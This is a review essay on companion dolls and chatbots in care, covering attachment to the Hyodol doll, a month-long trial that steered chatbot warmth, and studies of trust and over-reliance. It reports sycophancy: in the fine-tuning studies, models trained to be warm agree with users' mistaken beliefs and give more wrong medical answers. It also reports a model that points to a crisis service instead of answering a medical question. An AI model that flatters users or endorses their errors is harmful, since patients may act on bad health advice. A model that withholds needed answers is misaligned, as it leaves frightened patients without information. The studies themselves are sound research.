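The evidence that some users become attached is much stronger than the evidence that the doll improves their health. Jung and colleagues show photographs of dolls tucked under blankets and wearing hats and clothes that their owners had knitted. One has a note on it that reads "Thanks to you!" Lee reports interviews with 12 people who had kept the doll for about 18 months, all of whom treated it as a friend or a substitute for family. *Dual impacts of anthropomorphic relationships with companion robots at home* (Yoon, Lee and Sohn, 2026) includes mutual care, in which the user looks after the doll and the doll comforts the user, among the ways users treat Hyodol as a person.

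People can treat the doll as family even if it can't hold a convincing conversation. Lee, Yun and Park (2024), in *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots*, studied an earlier version that could only play its 10,000-plus recorded lines and couldn't understand replies. Users still answered it, with remarks like "Good boy! Have you eaten your meal?" One widow filmed herself playing with the doll and sent the video to her relatives, who gave it the family name. A married couple who found it hard to talk to each other took it to the park in a backpack and sat it between them on a bench, and the wife said they argued less.

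Lee (2025), in *Exploring the Use of Socially Assistive Robot*, reports that many of the 45 Korean Americans who tried this version enjoyed pretending to have a conversation with it. Users in South Korea also knew that the doll was artificial and chose to treat it as a person, which is relevant to the argument about deception. Over four months, the Korean Americans' depression and self-reported adherence improved, but their loneliness did not fall significantly.

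### The people who gave it back

Lee, Yun and Park gave the doll to 41 people, and six returned it within a week, mostly because they were too busy. After four months, the other 35 could keep it for free, but 11 chose not to.

Noise was the most common complaint. Five of the 11 disliked the doll's sudden remarks, and one switched it off because it talked over the television. Four were tired of the recorded messages. One woman said she "adored Hyodol at the beginning", until the repetition made her realise it was a robot. Three were too ill to do what the doll asked. A person with arthritis or poor sight may struggle to pat it when asked.

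The grandchild role caused some trouble. Several users were bothered by having to hold the doll's hand after every dose, and others felt guilty that they were too busy to play with it. People don't feel guilty about neglecting a pillbox. Guilt about the doll might count as a form of accountability if it makes a user take her tablets, but if it only makes her feel that she is letting down a child, the doll has given a lonely person another worry.

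The people who kept the doll were more attached to it than those who gave it back, but their self-reported adherence did not improve significantly more (P = .36). The groups had only 24 and 11 people, so the study could have missed a real difference. Even so, the result fits the New Zealand finding that patients could dislike their robot and still take their medicine.

A talking doll might also strike some adults as an insult. Nobody in the American study gave that as a reason for returning it, though two people said only that it was not good for them, and several thought it would suit somebody else. People who find the idea demeaning probably never sign up. The doll's role may also make it less insulting, since the user is the grandparent rather than the child. The reminders can still annoy users. Kim Choong-ki, a man in his sixties who has had a Hyodol for two years, told The Korea Herald's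 *Can AI robots replace family?* (2026) that "the nagging annoyed me" at first, but he later credited it with getting him up earlier and out for walks.

### Will the family still visit?

*S. Korea Turns to AI Dolls To Keep Older People Company* (Ma and Van Trieste) quotes Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old who has little contact with her daughter, as saying the doll is "better than my daughter" because it is always beside her. The nurse who recommended the doll has seen it ease depression, but she told The Star she worries that families may visit less if they think a machine is looking after their parents.

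Nobody has properly measured whether a doll like this reduces contact with family. In the Japanese trial, participants had contact with friends and relatives about 37 times a month both before and after, with or without a robot. That is mildly reassuring, but the confidence interval allows for a loss or gain of nearly eight contacts a month, and four weeks is too short for relatives to get out of the habit of calling. Among the Korean Americans, 13 of the 24 who kept the doll heard from their children only once every six months or less, while most of those who gave it back were in touch with theirs at least every three months. The most likely explanation is that people who rarely heard from their children had more use for a substitute.

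Users can also choose to withdraw from other people. Yoon Jae-duk, who has a different Korean companion robot called Dasom, told The Korea Herald that his conversations at senior centres never get far and that he would rather hurry back to Dasom. He may find the people there dull, or he may be giving up on people who would have become friends with a little more effort. Programme staff could find out which by recording how often users go out and who visits them, before the doll arrives and a year later.

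### When the doll goes away

Users who become attached to a doll can find it hard to be without it when it breaks or a trial ends. Kim Choong-ki's Hyodol was away for repair for a month. "I felt so empty," he said, adding that he just waited for it to come back. Jin Deok-soon, who has few friends and whose daughter had recently died, received hers on a three-month trial through a welfare centre. When the trial ended, she could not bring herself to return the doll. "I got attached," she said. "Without it, I feel bored and lonely."

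A newspaper chose these two people to interview, so their cases don't show how common such distress is. But Shin and Jeon found that Korean municipalities usually introduce the dolls with a two-year budget, and that the dolls' future becomes uncertain once this first funding runs out. A user could therefore lose a companion of two years because the council didn't renew the funding. Councils could avoid much of the harm cheaply by letting people keep the doll when the project ends, as the American researchers did, and by lending a replacement during repairs.

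Lee, Baek and Park interviewed the users when they took the dolls back after eight months. One older adult had told the doll, "I feel lonely without you." The researchers last measured loneliness at eight months, so their scores do not show how users felt once the doll was gone.

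## A month with chatbots of differing warmth

Nobody has compared the grandchild doll with the same doll in a plainer role, but researchers have made a similar comparison with a chatbot. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted how strongly one language model encouraged friendship with users, in five steps from cold and formal to warm and personal. About 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom each talked to one version for four weeks. The trial is far larger than any of the robot studies, and its groups differed in fewer ways than the groups in most of those studies. But the participants were not patients, and the researchers did not measure adherence.

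### Turning warmth up and down

A language model processes text through dozens of layers of calculation that represent the text as long lists of numbers. These numbers are the model's internal activity, and they differ between friendly and distant replies. A steering vector is a list of numbers that points in the direction of such a difference, here from distant to friendly. Adding it to the model's activity makes the replies friendlier, and subtracting it makes them more distant.

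Kirk and colleagues set the dose with a multiplier. At +1 they added the whole vector, and at +0.5 half of it. At 0 they left the model unchanged. At −0.5 they subtracted half the vector, and at −1 all of it.

They found the direction by training a vector on nearly 16,000 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair was relationship-seeking, with humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience or personal confidences, and the other was impersonal. They trained the vector to make the first kind more likely and the second less likely. The model was a version of Llama 3.1, which Meta lets anyone download, and was much smaller than the leading systems.

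The researchers steered the model instead of simply telling it to "be warm" because users can persuade a chatbot to abandon its instructions. They simulated users who asked it, halfway through a conversation, to act more like a close friend or more like a tool. Models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. In a separate test with 297 people, the replies seemed steadily warmer as the multiplier rose, and they stayed coherent. The warmer settings also made the model more likely to agree with users, so some of the apparent effects of warmth may be due to agreement.

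### Twenty conversations in four weeks

The researchers recruited 2,028 adults through an online panel, matched to the UK census on age, gender and race. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished the study. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday and earned £12 an hour.

Participants were randomly assigned to one of the five settings, with about 400 people at each. The conversation topic and the chatbot's memory were also randomly assigned. Half of the participants talked about their emotions and personal lives, while the other half debated UK policy. Half had a chatbot that could draw on summaries of their earlier conversations, while the other half had one that started afresh each time.

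In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session with the chatbot, and 87 per cent of them answered follow-up questions about a month later. Comparing the two studies helps to show which effects need repeated use, but it gives weaker evidence than comparisons within each study because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other.

### More likeable, but no more helpful

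The main results compare the two warm settings with the two cold ones. All ratings in this table use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm chatbots compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| Likeable | +7.4 points |
| Engaging | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
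| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People recognised the warm versions as friendlier, but warmth made almost no difference to how helpful they found the chatbot (the confidence interval runs from about −1.9 to 2.3 points). In the exercise studies, by contrast, a physical body and a human coach both raised ratings of usefulness.

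The study measured reliance by asking participants whether they wished they could discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, and whether they had used its information or acted on its advice. Someone who slept better after following its advice to skip evening coffee would score high. The measure therefore cannot distinguish over-reliance from reliance in general, because that would require knowing whether the advice was wrong.

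These figures also leave out the unsteered chatbot. A gap between warm and cold chatbots can arise because people enjoy warmth or because they dislike coldness. Few care providers would choose a deliberately cold chatbot. They would more realistically choose between a friendly reminder and a polite, neutral one, and the gap between those two is probably smaller.

Memory made little difference to most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed whether the chatbot had it. Similarly, the heart patients in Bogotá gained nothing measurable from a robot that used their names and recalled past sessions. Among chatbots without memory, warm ones scored 13 points higher than cold ones on how much they seemed to remember, so a friendly manner can apparently make people feel known.

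### Moderate warmth had the largest effect

Kirk and colleagues tested several levels of relationship-seeking, so they could see whether its effects rose steadily. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate level, around +0.5, and were lower at +1.

They compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort that an almost human robot can cause. People may like a chatbot that asks how their day went but find it false if it describes its own childhood. The trial tested only five settings, so the true peak could be some way above or below +0.5. It also varied all the relationship-seeking behaviours together, so it cannot show which of them people found excessive.

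The moderately warm setting that people liked best was also the one they became most attached to, so moderate warmth is not a safe compromise. Ordinary chatbots may already be close to that setting. Kirk and colleagues had another AI model score the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model matched a multiplier of about +0.27. A company that builds a pill reminder on such a model could therefore make it quite relationship-seeking without intending to.

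The researchers also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end of the month, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave or stay to say goodbye to the chatbot. Staying took time and earned no extra money, but 44 per cent stayed. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28 per cent said goodbye after one session. Some participants must have stayed out of politeness, but politeness alone doesn't easily explain the increase.

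Goodbyes were most common at moderate warmth but also fairly common at the coldest setting, so the warm and cold groups did not differ significantly overall. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 15.8 per cent felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent at the other settings. A cold manner can evidently hurt people too, at least when their friendly gesture gets a formal reply.

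### Liking fell while wanting grew

On a 100-point scale, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, a total of only about three points, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19 per session. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people getting used to the cold chatbots. The robotic seal's advantage in pleasure also shrank within weeks.

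Short trials therefore measure a friendly chatbot when people find it most appealing. Kirk and colleagues point out that AI companies face the same problem when they train models on people's preferences in single conversations, because people then prefer a warmth that they will value less after a month.

Attachment moved in the opposite direction. Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but not always. Someone may reach for their phone fifty times a day while enjoying it less and less, and in severe addictions people pursue a drug that gives them little pleasure. This trial used likeability and engagement ratings as measures of liking, and sadness at the end of the week's conversations as a measure of wanting.

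That sadness rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all the settings, and faster with warmer chatbots. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. They may have been growing more dependent all along, or they may simply have had more reason to be sad on the last Friday, as a patient might at the end of a good course of physiotherapy.

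### What "one in 23" means

Kirk and colleagues then looked at individuals and sorted them by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |

They treat the last pattern as a possible sign of dependency and report the effect of warmth as a number needed to harm. This is the number of people who have to be exposed to a risk for one more of them to be harmed, and it equals one divided by the difference in risk between the two groups. The number was 23, so about four more people in every 100 showed the pattern with a warm chatbot than with a cold one. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies rates of roughly 25 in 100 with a warm chatbot and 21 in 100 with a cold one.

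The number fell to 11, or about nine extra people per 100, when the researchers compared people who discussed emotions with a warm chatbot to people who discussed politics with a cold one. That comparison is closer to how people use companion chatbots, and to a doll that says it loves its user and asks about their mood.

"Harm" is a strong word for what the researchers counted, because the pattern depends only on the direction of change. It includes somebody whose enjoyment slipped from 70 to 69 while their sadness rose from 20 to 22, whether or not they neglected their friends, lost sleep or felt unable to stop. The estimate is also imprecise. The researchers tested only for an increase (P = .025), and a conventional 95 per cent interval would run from about zero to nine extra people per 100. The finding is a reason to watch for dependency in patients, but it does not show how many people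 became dependent because of warmth.

### No better health after a month

Participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The difference in emotional health between users of warm and cold chatbots was 0.00 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out even a small average effect in either direction. Social health was 0.04 standard deviations higher among users of warm chatbots (−0.02 to 0.10), not a significant difference.

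Warm chatbots improved people's mood by 2.5 points out of 100 immediately after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. A care service that measured mood right after each session could conclude that its companion was improving people's mental health when their depression and loneliness hadn't changed.

After a month, people who had discussed their emotions with a chatbot had slightly worse emotional health than those who had debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had stayed about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that talking about feelings with a chatbot takes time from something more useful, rather than doing direct harm. Such a small difference should not stop a care robot from asking about mood, especially if a nurse acts on the answer, but it does count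 against assuming that daily talk about feelings is good in itself.

A month with a warm chatbot also led people to rate AI assistants 11 points higher on seeming conscious and about 5 points higher on the likelihood of actually being conscious and having feelings. Most still thought AI was not truly conscious. The rise in perceived likelihood did not appear a month after a single session. In care, believing that a device has feelings could add to the guilt that some owners of the Korean doll felt when they were too busy to play with it.

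### From paid volunteers to patients

All the health results come from a general population, and many of these people already had company and little depression to relieve. An 82-year-old who goes most days without talking to anyone could gain more from a warm chatbot, as the lonely participants in the Japanese trial did from a robot with human operators. She could also become much more attached to it. The sample included older people, and the researchers checked that the results held after adjusting for age, but the main paper does not report older people's results separately.

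Older patients may also want a different manner. *Personalization of Conversational Agent-Patient Interaction Styles for Chronic Disease Management* describes questionnaire studies about COPD in which older people felt a closer bond with a paternalistic agent, which tells the patient what to do, and younger people with a deliberative one, which talks through the options. The pattern was significant in only one of the two analyses that tested it, so the evidence is tentative. Still, warmth may not be what matters most to patients who want clear instructions.

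The trial provides very little evidence about adherence. Participants had no treatment to follow, and they were paid to return, so the trial could not show whether warmth makes people return voluntarily. Dropout did not differ between the settings, but the payments may have hidden any effect.

Attachment is arguably acceptable in care if it keeps a patient exercising, but the evidence that it does so is poor. People grow fond of physiotherapists and walking groups, feel sad when the sessions end, and are healthier for having had them. If a warm coach got a heart patient through all 36 rehabilitation sessions, the benefit would outweigh a little sadness afterwards.

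In an experiment in the early 2000s, about 100 adults recorded their exercise for a month. Some had an animated coach on their home computer that made small talk, joked, sympathised and remembered what they had told it. Others had the same coach without these habits, or no coach. At the end, 69 per cent of those with the friendly coach chose a sentimental farewell over a brief one, compared with 35 per cent of those with the plain coach. But in the final nine days, both coached groups reported exercising for at least half an hour on about 6.2 days a week. With around 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit from the friendly coach.

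A more recent trial, *Human cues in eHealth to promote lifestyle change* (Cohen Rodrigues, de Buisonjé and colleagues, 2024), also separated types of humanlike cue. It gave 121 healthy people aged 18 to 30 a chatbot that encouraged them to walk more. For three weeks, the chatbot's messages had relational cues (such as empathy, humour and small talk), visual cues (such as a human picture and emoticons), both, or neither. Everyone got the same exercises and feedback.

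Neither kind of cue improved the working alliance, which is a patient's sense of having a bond with a helper and agreeing with them on goals and tasks. People who saw the visual cues completed the daily conversation on fewer days than the others (P < .001). Cohen Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that these cues confused people about whether the coach was human and raised their expectations. The visual version also replied after a delay, which may simply have annoyed people. Participants who reported a stronger alliance completed more days, but motivated people are likely to do both.

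Research with patients weakly supports the same conclusion. *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention* (Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues, 2026) studied 117 adults with cancer, average age 56, who used a relaxation app with a chatbot called Lumy. Lumy expressed empathy, called patients by their nicknames and celebrated their achievements. Patients rated their bond with Lumy at 4.0 out of 5, higher than their agreement with the app on goals (3.5) or tasks (2.8).

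Patients who agreed more with the app on tasks and goals in week 4 tended to be less distressed in week 10 (correlations of about −0.2), while their bond with the app had no significant link with distress (−0.10). The three correlations are too close together to show that the bond matters less. A link would also have been hard to detect because so many patients rated the bond near the maximum. Still, Schläpfer and colleagues reasonably conclude that designers should work on helping patients and the app agree on goals and tasks. For example, a patient who thinks breathing exercises are pointless may need a different exercise more than a kinder chatbot.

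*Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT* provides the best counterexample. It compared a physical robot, an on-screen figure and plain text as ways to deliver a cognitive behavioural therapy programme, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. People with the robot reported more adherence to the first exercise between sessions, scoring 3.9 on average, compared with 2.2 for the on-screen figure and 1.6 for text. Each group had only 13 people, and they rated their own adherence. The study also varied the machine's body rather than its warmth, so it supports the earlier finding that a physical presence can affect behaviour but doesn't show whether friendly talk helps.

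### Similar trials and longer studies

No published trial appears to have repeated the five-step design with older people or patients. The closest comparison in a general population is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), in which Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults, aged 40 on average, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some used text, others a neutral voice, and others an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive.

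The first version of the paper linked both voices to slightly less emotional dependence than text, after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. That adjustment can bias the comparison because the voice affected use, which averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. The revised version reports no significant effects of voice or topic. The trial therefore does not confirm that a warmer manner increases attachment, but it tested an expressive voice, which is a different and perhaps weaker change than having the chatbot simulate feelings and confide in the user.

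Fang and colleagues also found that people who chose to use the chatbot for longer ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and socialising less, even after accounting for how they were at the start. Heavy use may have caused this, or people whose month was going badly may have turned to the chatbot more.

Another trial raises doubts about whether companionship is what makes people want more. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to spend 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming. Kirk and colleagues had no group with a daily activity other than a chatbot, so part of the sadness they measured could come from losing a pleasant routine,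 although that cannot explain why warm chatbots caused more sadness than cold ones.

Studies that last a year are less reassuring, but they observe how people choose to use chatbots instead of assigning that use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and linked sustained companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and although the researchers corrected for dropout statistically, the missing users may have fared differently. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) reports a 12-month survey of more than 2,000 adults in four countries. According to PsyPost's article on the study, *turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds*, using chatbots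 for companionship may make loneliness worse. The participants were 40 years old on average, so most had different lives from the typical user of a care robot.

Trials with older people remain small. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* found eight randomised trials with 611 participants, but its estimate for loneliness used only three of them, with 190 participants in total. Loneliness fell by an average of 0.67 on a scale similar to *d*, but the confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, which is compatible with large benefit, no benefit or serious harm.

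People who are ill have mostly tried these systems in studies without a comparison group. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* describes a study in which eight people with early dementia tried a GPT-4 companion for a month. They enjoyed the novelty but wanted more consistent and meaningful conversation, and they stressed that the companion could not replace human contact. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* covers a study in which 17 older people in London and eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka considered a companion robot that used a language model. They saw the appeal of its company but worried about slow replies, awkward turn-taking, shallow conversation, privacy and the loss of human contact.

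## Warm manner, wrong answers and over-reliance

People in the month-long chatbot trial said they relied more on warm chatbots, but the trial could not show whether they followed more wrong advice. Warmth could cause this in two ways. Training a language model to be warm may make it give more wrong answers, and people may question a friendly machine less than a plain one. Researchers can study the first without users, by asking a model the same questions before and after making it warmer. To study the second, they have to give people both right and wrong advice and see which they follow.

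### Training models to sound caring

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) made five language models warmer and tested the effect on their accuracy. The smallest was a version of Llama, and the largest was GPT-4o, which the exercise robots at Carnegie Mellon used for small talk.

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite every reply in a warmer style. They told it to validate the user's feelings and sound like a trusted friend while keeping all the facts unchanged, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They then trained the five models further on the rewritten replies, a process called fine-tuning. In principle, this should have changed the models' manner without teaching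 them any new facts.

Each model answered the same questions before and after this training. The medical questions were exam questions that the researchers reworded to sound as if a worried relative were asking ("My brother, a 15-year-old..."). Wrong answers increased on every kind of question.

| Type of question | Average rise in wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
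| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points across all the questions. The original models were wrong 4 to 35 per cent of the time, depending on the task, so this was a relative increase of about 60 per cent. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, but the 7.4-point average is a better guide to an ordinary question.

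A summary of the work, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives a medical example. Most models correctly reply that coughing does not prevent a heart attack, but a warm one may call coughing "an interesting response" to one. Someone who trusted that answer might cough instead of calling an ambulance.

The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew from 7.4 to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and the gap shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

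Warm models also agreed more often with users who were wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. When the user stated a mistaken belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models', and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. A widower might write, "I've been so low since my wife died. I missed yesterday's tablet, so I should take two today, shouldn't I?" His message combines a mistaken belief with sadness, and companies design warm companions for people like him.

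### Is warmth really to blame?

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models' rates. The conversations and the training method therefore cannot explain the warm models' whole loss of accuracy. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but their error rates still rose by 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

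Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and the smallest did worse only on general knowledge. A care company could therefore run the usual tests on its warm chatbot and find no problem, even if the chatbot gives patients worse answers in conversation.

But a cold model is not a neutral baseline, because direct, concise replies may themselves be more accurate, which could hide damage from the training. In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues reported the missing comparison for three small models in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained one copy of each model on 15,870 conversations in their original wording and another on warm versions of the same conversations. The table gives each model's score on 500 medical exam questions.

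| Model | Before training | Original wording | Warm wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen3 | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 58% | 59% |

Medical accuracy fell by almost the same amount with or without the warm wording. A one-point difference here is only five questions. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the damage came from training on long, casual conversations that had little in common with the test questions.

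Their objection is convincing for small models but less so for large ones, because Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold comparison on three larger models and used about a tenth as many conversations. Neither team trained a large model on the original wording, so nobody knows how much of the loss in those models is due to warmth.

Shi and colleagues then trained the small models on 4,803 examples that more closely resembled the test questions. The warm versions stayed within two points of their original medical scores, but their scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points on an honesty test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says otherwise. In the first experiment, however, the warm versions had scored higher on honesty than those trained on the original wording, so this isn't clear proof that warmth makes models less honest.

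Matching the tone to the task gave more consistent results. Some versions learned to be warm when offering emotional support, professional about medicine and firm with users who were wrong. They scored higher on honesty than the uniformly warm versions with all three models in both experiments, though in the second experiment they scored two to four points lower on the medical exam.

Simply telling a model to be warm can also make it less accurate. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its general-knowledge score fell from 73 to 62 per cent. Telling it to be warm about feelings but direct about facts avoided this loss. The same instruction to be warm in every reply cut Llama's score on a medical reasoning test from 43 to 22 per cent but raised its mathematics score. Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructions had smaller and less consistent effects than training.

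An emotional message can make a model less accurate even without warmth training. The unmodified Llama's medical reasoning score fell from 43 to 29 per cent when the question came with an emotional remark, partly because the model sometimes suggested a crisis service instead of answering. A frightened patient who asks about a drug interaction could be left without the information they need.

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training that made models warmer and safer, although their general-knowledge scores fell modestly.

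None of this applies to a machine with a fixed script. The smart speaker that adjusted insulin doses followed set rules, so a friendlier voice would not have changed the dose. A company that wants a warm companion could use a language model for conversation and fixed rules for doses. Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may lose more accuracy or less.

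### Rated trust and advice followed

Many experiments on humanlike machines measure how much people say they trust the machine. In Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026), *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, 140 older adults viewed storyboards in which a voice assistant reminded a man of routine tasks or alerted him to emergencies, and explained why. They rated the assistant more favourably when it had an agreeable personality. These ratings matter if they predict whether someone keeps the assistant switched on, but the study did not test whether participants would follow a wrong reminder.

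Some studies don't compare the humanlike machine with a plainer one. In *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups*, Boumans, Cramer and colleagues (2025) showed videos of a humanlike hospital avatar to 165 adults over the age of 40. The avatar wore the hospital's uniform and used its leaflets to answer questions. Viewers who imagined themselves as patients rated their trust at 3.9 out of 6. That could be a reasonable level of trust in an avatar that answers from hospital leaflets, but the study can't show how much of it came from the face or the uniform.

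In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) measured people's behaviour. They gave 199 adults (average age 46) six difficult general-knowledge questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot showed its answer to each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. The chatbot was neutral for about half of the participants. For the rest, it began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web or ask another AI before answering.

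People with the warm chatbot were more likely to accept its wrong answers (P = .030), and the published coefficient implies that warmth roughly doubled the odds. The odds of accepting a right answer also nearly doubled, so warmth probably made people agree more whether or not the chatbot was right. Yazan and colleagues stress the result for wrong answers because the effect on right answers fell just short of significance (P = .057). A general effect on agreement is uncertain, because the effect was not significant when the researchers analysed all the answers together (P = .077).

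Warmth did not detectably change how often people checked the answers elsewhere or how many questions they got right. Checking seemed to be mostly a personal habit. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People may check a friendly machine just as often as a less friendly one, but be more inclined to believe it when sources conflict.

The most relevant experiment on health advice concerns a chatbot's role as well as its tone. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, 2025) showed 61 community health workers in rural India messages from four imaginary chatbots. One was neutral, one described what most local health workers did, one told stories about a fellow health worker, and one spoke for the health department. The workers saw both right and wrong advice and said whether they would follow it.

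The workers liked the storytelling chatbot best, but it also encouraged them to follow wrong advice. The official chatbot, which they liked least, helped them distinguish right advice from wrong. A health service that chose a chatbot by how much people like it could therefore pick the riskier one. The evidence is thin, however, because the workers made only 244 decisions, or about 15 for each combination of chatbot, difficulty and correctness. A colleague's story also adds more than friendliness, because it gives the reader a reason to think the advice has worked, even if the chatbot invented the colleague.

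Other experiments found no effect on trust. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, describes mixed results from experiments on humanlike features. In one, a mismatch between an agent's voice and appearance did not change trusting behaviour, and in another, humanlike explanations did not raise trust. In the points game with GPT-4o described earlier, participants trusted the most humanlike chatbot no more than the plainest one.

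In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), researchers gave a panel of three AI advisers photographs, names and a conversational tone. People judged income, reoffending and dating outcomes about as accurately with this panel as with a plain one. The humanlike condition had only about 30 people per task, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Accuracy can also stay the same when people rely on advice more, because the extra right advice they accept may cancel out the extra wrong advice.

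### More good advice followed, and more bad

A friendlier agent may still be worth having, because many patients ignore good advice. *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* (An, Yi and Lyu, 2025) reviewed 72 papers and found that older adults were mostly reluctant to accept such agents. Their reasons included unreliable benefits, loss of independence and worries about privacy.

This table uses invented numbers to compare a plain medication agent with a friendly one. Each gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong.

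| Invented example | Followed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice (90) | Plain 54, friendly 72 | Plain 36, friendly 18 |
| Wrong advice (10) | Plain 3, friendly 6 | Plain 7, friendly 4 |

With the friendly agent, patients follow 80 per cent of the right advice instead of 60 per cent. They also follow 60 per cent of the wrong advice instead of 30 per cent, so over-reliance rises along with adherence to good advice. A trial that measured only how often patients followed the agent's advice would record an improvement from 57 to 78 per cent.

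Whether patients are better off depends on what the advice is about. If each piece of correct advice they follow prevents one missed dose, the friendly agent prevents 18 more missed doses and causes three more mistakes. It then does more harm than good if a mistake is more than six times as harmful as a missed dose. An extra vitamin tablet would not be that harmful, but an extra dose of insulin could be.

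Wadhwa and colleagues measure calibrated trust by subtracting the share of wrong advice followed from the share of right advice followed. The friendly agent scores worse than the plain one on this measure (20 points compared with 30), even though patients make the right decision more often with the friendly agent (76% of the time, compared with 61%).

Now suppose warmth also makes the agent less accurate, so 20 pieces of advice are wrong instead of 10. If patients follow the same shares of right and wrong advice as before, they follow 64 right pieces and 12 wrong ones. That is ten more right and nine more wrong than with the plain agent. A mistake then needs to be only slightly worse than a missed dose for the plain agent to be the better choice.

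Designers can try to make patients more likely to follow correct advice without also making them more likely to follow wrong advice. For example, a friendly robot could show the patient when they last took a medicine before it suggests another dose, so the patient has a chance to catch a mistaken reminder like the ones in the New Zealand lung trial.

### From voice assistants to chatbots

In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (2018), Timothy Bickmore and colleagues had 54 people put medical questions to Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant and then say what they would do. Participants completed only 168 of 394 tasks, or 43 per cent. In 49 of the completed tasks, the action they chose could have caused some harm, and in 27 of those it could have caused death.

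These figures don't measure how often harm occurs in everyday life, because nobody acted on the advice and the tasks included medication and emergency scenarios in which a mistake could be dangerous. The study also did not compare more and less humanlike assistants. It is now mainly of historical interest, because those assistants often failed to understand a question or give any useful answer, whereas a chatbot built on a language model nearly always answers fluently. Its mistakes can therefore be harder to notice.

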